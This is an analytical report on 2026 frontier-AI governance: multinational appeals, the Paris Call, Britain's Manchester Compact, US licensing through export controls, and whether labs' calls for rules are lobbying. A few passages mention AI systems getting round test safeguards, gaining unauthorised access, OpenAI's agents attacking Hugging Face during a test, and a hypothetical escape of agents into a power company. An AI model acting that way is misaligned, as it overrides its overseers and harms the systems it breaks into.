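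The other countries at the launch were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Most sent a president or prime minister's signature, and a few a foreign minister's. That is a wider range of countries than usually signs anything about AI safety. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round the safeguards on tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and made three requests:

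1. Companies should develop open safety procedures, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN member states should build on what exists and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI passes certain thresholds of capability.

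These leaders' third request went beyond what Altman and Amodei asked of the Council and came closer to what OpenAI had wanted in 2023. But the leaders promised only to explore the idea of a new institution, and it would still be much weaker than OpenAI's inspectorate. It could call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but the leaders did not ask for it to be able to restrict the model.

The first request, for mandatory testing, is also incomplete. The leaders addressed it to companies, but a test is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it. Most of the signatories could have required testing in their own markets without waiting for anyone. The EU, which includes eight of the twenty countries, had already partly done so.

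The appeal's missing signatures matter more than its wording. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Russia had not signed either, so the appeal had no support from any permanent member of the Security Council. It is odd that Britain and France did not sign, given what Miliband and Barrot said the same week, but both governments had their own plans, which may explain it.

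### The Paris Call

France's plan came out on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought governments, companies and researchers together in Paris. Companies signed the resulting Paris Call, which they had not done with the September appeal. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Of the six powers that Stanciuc had found missing in September, only the United States, China and India had still not signed.

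The nine companies on the same list include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not Google, Meta, Musk's SpaceX or any Chinese developer. The list was still changing when governments published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, but adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero. The Canadian text also calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to these.

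The signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish all but the sensitive results in a standard, comparable format. They would also share warnings about serious incidents and agree on how to classify them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, while developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

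This is very nearly what Altman had asked the Council for seven weeks earlier, and the governments that wanted to agree to it now had. But a company that wants to avoid an evaluation could argue that the evaluation isn't appropriate. The signatories also made no commitment to a new mechanism for incidents beyond exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Two of the promises are firmer. Developers committed to having mechanisms that can shut down a model they control, including one still in training or used only inside the company. These are the right cases to cover, given that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, but the text doesn't give anyone outside the company the authority to order a shutdown. Developers also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. That could matter a lot in a country with strict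 standards, but it has no effect on a company based in a country without any until the government writes some.

The developers were more cautious about open models. They acknowledged that abliteration, a technique for editing a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, is dangerous and that it is important to address it without losing the benefits of open development, but they did not say how. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA had criticized the whole document as too weak.

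### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Three days after the meeting, Britain and Norway agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to work more closely on AI security and international governance, among other things. Britain still had its own project but was no longer keeping its distance from the governments behind the September appeal.

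On 30 November, the same day that Amodei and Altman published their latest proposals on pacing, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the British project the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

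The G20 is a sensible place to try because its members include all six powers missing from the September appeal, as well as Russia. But it has no treaty powers and normally works by consensus, so the United States could greatly weaken the compact before agreeing to it. Burnham could also go ahead without the Americans, as the other members did in November 2025 when they adopted a declaration at the Johannesburg summit despite a US boycott. But a compact on frontier AI without the country that has most of the leading labs would be worth much less than a declaration on debt or climate.

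According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham wants to settle international principles before passing a dedicated British law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. The argument for this order is that companies would face one set of rules instead of many. But Britain could regulate Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, without other countries' permission, and a working British law could show them that regulation is possible. Three years after Sunak said it was too early to legislate, Britain still needed companies' agreement to test their models.

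### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States has been more willing to make arrangements with China alone. Before Xi's state visit in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a potential "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. They had not agreed on one at that point.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent for a similar agreement on AI. Each country promised to tell the other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Neither had to admit inspectors or give up warheads. They wanted to prevent the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and AI agents make that kind of mistake easy. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American lab and broke into a Chinese power company, the attack would come from American computers,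 and officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether anybody had ordered it.

A channel like this depends on the governments knowing about the incident. Nuclear weapons belong to armies, which report to their governments, but an AI agent belongs to a company, which may be slow to notice or report an escape. To warn the other in time, each government would need to require its own companies to report escapes within hours or days.

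The G7 had also discussed sharing information about incidents at its Évian summit in June. Brookings noted that the summit produced nine declarations, including one on protecting children online that contained commitments on how chatbots should treat children. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's 2023 voluntary code for AI developers.

### Statements, promises and law

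The table groups these responses by how much they require. For comparison, it also includes some national and regional rules and the promises 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish plans for handling severe risks.

| Measure | Who is taking part | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **Statements** | | |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Nothing specific |
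| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | China | Nothing; proposes principles and UN talks |
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nothing; asks UN members to explore an institution |
| **Voluntary commitments** | | |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish safety plans and follow them |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Share evaluations and warnings; companies keep a means of shutdown |
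| US framework for access before release, 2026 | Leading US developers | Show models to the government, officially by choice |
| **Binding rules** | | |
| EU AI Act, duties for the largest models, from 2025 | Developers that sell in the EU | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents |
| China's rules on generative AI, from 2023 | Companies that offer it to the Chinese public | Pass a security assessment, largely about content |
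| California's SB 53, from 2026 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents |
| US export controls | American companies with foreign customers | Get permission, or stop supplying |
| **Under discussion in late 2026** | | |
| US–China notification mechanism | The two governments | Warn each other about serious incidents |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Not settled |

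All the binding measures in the table come from national, state or regional governments. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI is a treaty, but it binds only countries that ratify it and leaves them much freedom in how they apply it to private companies. The EU's rules probably reach furthest in practice, because few developers want to give up European customers. They require developers to manage the risks of large models, but not to get a licence before releasing them.

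### Licensing at home

The United States, the government most hostile to global rules, has done the most to control individual models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is still a licensing system.

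On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen the government act against Anthropic.

The executive order gives the government the early look at a model that a licensing agency would have. Export controls add such an agency's power to refuse or withdraw permission, at least as a threat, because a company that sells a model over the internet has customers worldwide and can't easily do without them. A developer that knows the government can block its model after release has a strong reason to submit it beforehand and wait for approval, so access that is officially voluntary can be close to compulsory.

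Amodei published his essay asking Congress to let the government block dangerous models two days before Anthropic had to withdraw its own. The government acted without such a law, and without the limits Anthropic had suggested to prevent abuse. Acting this way can be fast, which is useful if a model really is dangerous. It is also easy to abuse, because a company that has annoyed the administration has no standard it can show it has met.

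Trump's officials could reply that they object to foreigners controlling American AI, not to the American government controlling it. This is a consistent view of sovereignty, and it fits with Kratsios telling the Council that countries should rely on their own capacity. It fits less well with Trump's promise to leave AI "exactly where it is", or with his officials' argument in 2025 that centralised control leads to tyranny, since the control they now exercise is about as centralised as it could be.

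When the US government restricts an American model, customers in countries such as Canada or Kenya lose access too, and their governments have no vote on the decision. This helps to explain why close American allies have been so interested in forums, compacts and shared tests. It also gives Fu's complaint about hegemony more force.

In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Allies who rely on American models therefore can't tell how demanding the tests were for the models Washington has let through.

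## Are the calls for controls a form of lobbying?

The company leaders who asked the Security Council for common tests also employ lobbyists, and some of them help pay for election campaigns. Many critics think the public requests and the lobbying have the same purpose. When the *Pacing the Frontier* statement came out in July 2026, the policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous for America's two leading labs to seek limits on the whole sector, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Others thought the labs were trying to stop newer competitors from rising the way they had.

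### The moat argument

Investors call whatever protects a business from competitors its moat. The critics suspect that company leaders want regulation as a moat. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies ask for regulation of their own industry when they expect to gain from it.
2. Rules for frontier AI would hurt small developers more than large ones.
3. Governments would need the large companies' help to write and apply the rules, so those companies could shape them.
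4. The best explanation of the requests is therefore that the companies want to keep competitors out, whatever their leaders say about extinction.

The economist George Stigler made the classic case for the first premise in 1971. He argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, because a government can do things for them that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. His examples included occupational licences and weight limits on trucks, which helped the railways. Economists now call it regulatory capture when an industry's regulation is shaped to serve the industry instead of the public.

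AI has the features that make regulatory capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast innovation, a few firms with most of the resources, and regulators who know much less than the companies they regulate. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to the companies' experts. Capture doesn't require bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. An official who learns only from OpenAI's engineers what a safety test should measure may sincerely come to see the subject as they do.

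In 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the economics behind the second premise. They showed that a company can profit from something that raises its own costs, as long as it raises its rivals' costs more. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

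The calls for these rules could be partly lobbying even if many of the people making them have nothing to gain. Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained why in the same year. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the ban too, because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers made the money. In AI, the researchers who fear extinction would be the Baptists. Altman or Amodei could be both at once, because each could really be afraid while running a company that would benefit.

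### A worked example

If a law required tests, audits and reports that cost every developer $20 million a year, the cost would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 100% for a company with $20 million. The table also shows the effect of exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Share spent on compliance, no exemption | Share spent on compliance, with exemption |
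|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 100% | 0% |
| $400 million | 5% | 0% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company closes, but the largest has also lost $20 million. If the largest keeps half of any extra sales as profit, it needs $40 million in new sales to break even, which means taking every customer from two such small companies. Taking every customer from a third puts it $10 million ahead. So the law is profitable for the largest company if it has many small rivals, or if one of them would have become a big one.

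With the exemption, no start-up closes because of the law, and the large company has spent $20 million without gaining any of the start-ups' customers. The harm to competition falls instead on medium-sized developers. The company with $600 million in revenue pays about 17 times as large a share of its revenue as the biggest company does. A developer just under the limit also has a reason to stay small or sell itself to a much larger company.

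Such exemptions already exist in law. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. OpenAI's 2023 plan for an inspectorate also left out weaker models. These exemptions count against the simplest version of the moat argument, which depends on the rules burdening small companies.

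### The displacement argument

Another suspicion is that company leaders support distant global rules to avoid national rules that are close to passing. A company gives up nothing by endorsing an inspectorate that governments may never create. Meanwhile, it can tell a state legislature that such an important matter belongs to Congress, and tell Congress that the matter needs international agreement.

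The moat and displacement arguments predict opposite behaviour. A company that wants rules to keep out competitors should support strict ones soon, while it is ahead, whereas one that wants to delay rules should support proposals that are years away and show little enthusiasm for bills about to be voted on. A weak national law that overrides stricter local ones is probably the only kind that would serve both motives.

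In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, the sponsors of three state AI laws asked the labs to agree on pacing among themselves, but added that they did not see this as a replacement for action by governments. They seem to have had in mind the risk that such an agreement would displace government action.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI was lobbying in Europe before its leaders made any of their 2023 calls for controls. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reports this from documents that the European Commission released under freedom-of-information rules. The EU was drafting its AI Act, which sets strict duties for "high risk" systems, and OpenAI feared that the law would put all its general-purpose models in that group. In a seven-page paper in September 2022, OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system,"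 though it accepted that people could use the model for risky purposes.

The company also wanted the EU to drop an amendment that covered systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work. It sought exceptions in education and employment, such as for drafting exam questions or job descriptions. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put lighter duties on powerful general models, a separate category that OpenAI supported. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

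These documents are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of its influence, since Microsoft and Google had been asking for much the same thing. They also contradict Altman's later licensing plan less than the headline suggests, because a company can consistently want light rules for weak models and strict rules for dangerous ones. OpenAI wrote the paper two months before it released ChatGPT, and Altman's plan would not have covered GPT-3.

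Altman's behaviour in May 2023 is harder to defend. That month he asked senators for a licensing agency, and he also told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon took this back. But the European Parliament was considering milder duties for models like his than the licensing he had asked for, such as assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training data.

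The companies then had a chance to support a specific bill in California. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down (Maginative, *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*). *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum" and pointed out that it did not require licensing.

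OpenAI opposed it anyway. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states would compete with those agencies for the few people who understand AI. It said states could still deal with deepfakes and biased hiring. The company instead supported three bills in Congress on a federal testing institute, access to research resources, and education. None of them would have required developers to test their models.

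Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers also wrote a letter attacking the company's position.

OpenAI had a reasonable point about federal expertise, since a state attorney general is not well placed to judge whether a model would help somebody build a weapon. But Congress had passed no equivalent law and was not close to passing one, so opposing the state bill meant having no binding rule for some time. The bill was also much weaker than the licensing Altman had asked for fifteen months before his company opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

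The clearest evidence for displacement comes from 2025, when Wiener was promoting SB 53, a milder bill mostly about disclosure. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom asking California to accept other frameworks in place of its own. Lehane (2025) suggested treating developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. In its account of the letter, OpenAI (2025) compared state AI laws to state-by-state rules on transistors during the space race.

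That request still allowed for some rules, because the European code has a binding law behind it. But the federal agreements were voluntary, so a developer could have satisfied California by choosing to cooperate with a federal agency that had no power over it.

OpenAI had changed its position by August 2026, when it asked California for more regulation after its own security incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Three days after that report, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom strongly supporting SB 1119, a bill to protect children who use companion chatbots. Displacement can't easily explain this support, since SB 1119 was a state bill, close to becoming law, about products already on sale. OpenAI also gave up little by supporting it, because by its own account the bill built on measures it already backed.

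### Anthropic's record

On the same day that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. In response to the argument for waiting, Anthropic (2024) agreed that the federal government might be the best place for rules on catastrophic risk, but feared that Congress would not act in time. The company thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years.

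Anthropic had first helped to weaken the bill by asking for amendments, many of which were adopted. The original bill would have created a government division to issue detailed guidance. It would also have let the state act against a developer before any harm had happened. The amended version removed the division and gave the state much narrower power to act before harm. Amodei still worried that the attorney general could go to court too early, that companies had too little time to report incidents, and that people might abuse the whistleblower protections.

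A critic could fairly say that Anthropic supported the bill only after removing much of what could hurt the company. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so fixed rules would probably require the wrong ones. It added that stricter rules might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years". In June 2026, 22 months later, Amodei asked for a federal power to block dangerous models. If Anthropic had only been stalling, it would have had little reason to set itself a date, let alone keep to it.

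In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only frontier developer listed as a supporter in the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. By then legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties, and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

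Anthropic acknowledged that SB 53 would mostly require things that it and other leading labs already did. Salop and Scheffman's theory fits best here. If a company already publishes long safety reports, a law requiring them costs it almost nothing, while a competitor that publishes little has to hire people. The competitors in question are large, since SB 53 spares start-ups. Anthropic said it wanted a "level playing field" because otherwise labs might cut back on safety to compete. That is both a commercial reason and a safety reason to support the same law.

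### New York, and the other companies

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to SB 53 than the one the legislature had passed. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the signed version but still asked for a federal law. Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the State Assembly, faced opposition from a political committee that OpenAI's president had helped to fund.

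The table compares positions on these laws. Google and Meta objected to SB 1047 in letters to Wiener, and Meta said the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, as ThePrint reported.

| Measure | Support from industry | Opposition or requests to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, drafts of 2022–23 | OpenAI backed lighter duties for general models | OpenAI, Microsoft and Google opposed "high risk" status for general models |
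| SB 1047 (California, 2024; vetoed) | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments; Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI asked the state to accept other frameworks instead |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic, once amended | A committee funded by OpenAI's president and investors fought its sponsor |
| SB 5 (Connecticut, 2026) | None identified | The trade group CCIA asked for a veto |
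| SB 1119 (California, 2026) | OpenAI | None identified |

Meta had not signed the Statement on AI Risk, so its opposition to SB 1047 was at least consistent. Google's opposition was less consistent, because Hassabis had signed the statement. Musk supported the bill although his company xAI was building models large enough to fall under it.

### One federal law in place of the states'

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The federal law can set a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, which states may add to. A company that operates nationwide has good reasons to prefer one set of rules. But if the federal law requires little and bars states from requiring more, the result is close to deregulation.

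In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies which worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI rules. Republicans in Congress then tried to impose a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, without a federal law to replace them. Amodei publicly opposed the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

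President Trump tried another way that December, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also cut off certain federal broadband money from states whose laws were too "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax it expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast noted that the total depends on CCIA's assumptions. The same analysis counted 131 new state AI laws in 2025, which is better evidence that companies face a real inconvenience.

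Congress gradually moved towards attaching conditions to any override of state laws. A House draft in June 2026 would have overridden them for three years, and a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covered developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP. It would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would instead set minimum federal requirements and leave stronger state laws in place.

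Senate negotiators had meanwhile considered a bigger trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. For companies, this would combine the strongest control Amodei had asked for with the uniform rules OpenAI had wanted for years. Whether that is regulatory capture depends on how the government would use its power to block models. If it never used that power, the bill would be a poor exchange for state laws already in force.

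### Spending on lobbyists

American companies must report how much they spend on lobbying the federal government. The table gives the figures for the first half of 2026 from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays a Financial Times report.

| Company | January to June 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | Similar to earlier years |
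| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, and Anthropic alone overtook the chip maker Nvidia, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. From July to September, the three companies spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review of lobbying disclosures by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

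The growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying spending is striking, but the totals are still ordinary for large technology companies. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in six months.

The totals also don't show what the lobbyists asked for, because a company has to disclose which bills it lobbied on but not whether it wanted them to pass. If Amodei's staff spent a million dollars supporting a testing law and OpenAI's spent the same amount trying to weaken it, the two forms would look much alike. POGO noted that some companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

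### The 2026 midterm elections

Campaign money is easier to interpret because the donors choose sides in public. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and related groups before the midterms. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The total combines donors on opposing sides, and the Center campaigns for tighter limits on political money.

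The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI's investors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that committees with such backing wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money, and Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The condition is weaker than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work lets it spend other donors' money on campaigns.

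The two networks spent $50.7 million in the party primaries. About 42% of that, $21.3 million, went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in New York City. He lost to Micah Lasher in June, though he thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Brockman's part in this is the most damaging fact for OpenAI. He co-wrote the 2023 post that proposed an international inspectorate, and in November 2026 he and Altman proposed limits on superintelligence. In between, he helped fund the campaign against a legislator whose law asked large developers for safety plans and incident reports. He could say that he wants national and international rules and objects only to rules made by individual states. That position is coherent, but it is also what we would expect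 if the displacement argument is right.

The committees became more careful in the autumn, when voters were angry about datacentres and jobs. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million available, according to Bot Mutiny. It had also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

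The 2026 midterm results were poor for the AI industry. The biggest general-election bet by AI super PACs lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed, and Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow" to efforts against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Democrats won control of Congress, helped in part by voters who opposed datacentres (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

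Broader totals can mislead because they combine AI spending with that of cryptocurrency companies, which spent more. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) later put crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

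Election spending therefore didn't produce the Congress that Leading the Future wanted, though this doesn't show that the donors were innocent. The split between the networks is still a problem for any theory that treats "the industry" as one actor with one interest. Stigler's railways all wanted lighter trucks on the roads, whereas the heads of the two leading AI companies, or their colleagues, were funding opposite sides of the same primary.

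### What research on capture has found

Most of the evidence so far comes from journalists and campaigners. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines how public comments bring evidence to regulators, cites two academic studies of industry influence on AI policy.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like and how companies tried to achieve it. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research.

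So these experts feared something closer to displacement than to a moat. Interviews are a sensible way to study how influence works, since much of it happens in private meetings. But they can't measure how often it succeeds, and people who study regulatory capture may be especially inclined to see it.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge analyse the legal effects of technologies that companies present as protective. They argue that a company's own evaluations and alignment methods can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. OpenAI's 2022 paper for the EU, for example, described the company's safety measures at length and suggested that they should keep its models out of the high-risk group. *Anti-Regulatory AI* does not measure how much regulation has changed because of such safety work.

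An older method would give firmer results. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 American federal rules with the changes agencies then made. The agencies tended to move towards what businesses had asked for, but not towards what other groups had. Researchers could do the same for AI by comparing each company's requested amendments with the final text of SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Even then, a change that a company requested might have happened without the request, or might simply have improved the law.

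### Replies to the suspicion

Altman was warning about AI before OpenAI was founded in December 2015. Early that year, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and in a second post he asked governments to regulate it. This makes it very hard to believe that he invented the danger in 2023 to protect ChatGPT. His early warnings are less helpful in judging any particular request, because he could have sincerely feared AI for ten years and still prefer the safety rule that suits his business.

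Some of the requests would also cost the proposers more than anyone else. Suppose developers had to wait 30 days before releasing a new frontier model. A company whose model would earn $5 billion a year would lose about $410 million, and a start-up whose model would earn $10 million would lose about $820,000. Both would lose the same share of a year's sales, unlike with the fixed cost of $20 million. The start-up might still run out of money while it waits, but a law could exempt it.

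A limit's design also affects whether the leading company keeps its lead. If two companies can each improve by only ten points a year, the one ahead stays ahead, but if both have to stop at the same level, the other can catch up. A leading company that proposes a common ceiling is therefore offering to give up its lead, at least for a while. OpenAI's limits of November 2026 look more like a ceiling than a limit on yearly improvement, though the ceiling could rise over time.

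*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* challenges the first premise of the moat argument, observing that large technology companies have often exploited existing regulation instead of seeking new rules to protect themselves. The record on AI laws mostly fits this. SB 1047 offered OpenAI, Google and Meta a moat, and all three objected to the bill. The paper's observation does not rebut the displacement argument, and arguably strengthens it.

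Finally, a self-interested proposal can still be right. DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. It was a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, because it stood to profit by selling substitutes that smaller producers would struggle to develop. Governments agreed on limits in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

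The comparison works because scientists could measure ozone without DuPont's help. Motives matter more when the public has to rely on the company's word. If Anthropic claims that a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards, outsiders need to consider what Anthropic gains from the claim only if they can't test the model themselves.

### Telling a sincere request from a strategic one

Nobody can read Altman's mind, but sincere and strategic companies should behave differently in some situations.

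The new version of the FRONTIER Act offers one such test. A company that mainly wants safety should be able to accept a federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, since stricter state rules do not make anyone less safe. A company that mainly wants to escape state regulation will support the federal law only while it is a ceiling, which stops states from going further. Cost is also a legitimate reason to prefer a ceiling, so the most informative response would be an offer to accept much stricter federal rules in exchange for a ceiling.

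Companies' private requests are also evidence. Perrigo could compare OpenAI's public statements with its lobbying only because European officials had to release the documents. American disclosure forms don't allow this comparison. Companies could publish every amendment they request, as Anthropic and OpenAI partly did in their letters on SB 1047, and Congress could require them to state their position on each bill.

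Another possible test is whether executives change their positions when their companies' rank changes. An executive who wants strict rules to keep competitors out should lose interest in them after falling behind, while one who wants time to catch up should start to favor pauses. Musk signed the pause letter only months before he announced his own AI company. The timing is consistent with wanting time to catch up, but it doesn't prove that motive, since he had worried publicly about AI for years.

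Perhaps the best test of a company's motives is to change its proposal so that it keeps the safety benefit but loses the commercial one. In the worked example, the large developer could pay $200 million a year, or 2% of its revenue, to cover the audits of ten small ones. Every model would still be audited. A company that wants the audits should at least be willing to discuss the price, while one that wants to drive out small developers will find reasons to refuse.

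## What have other researchers and campaigners said?

Yoshua Bengio, who opened the Security Council's meeting on 23 September 2026, was not selling a frontier model, so the suspicions about Altman's and Amodei's motives mostly don't apply to him. He asked for much more than they did and rejected their explanation for why they keep racing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*.

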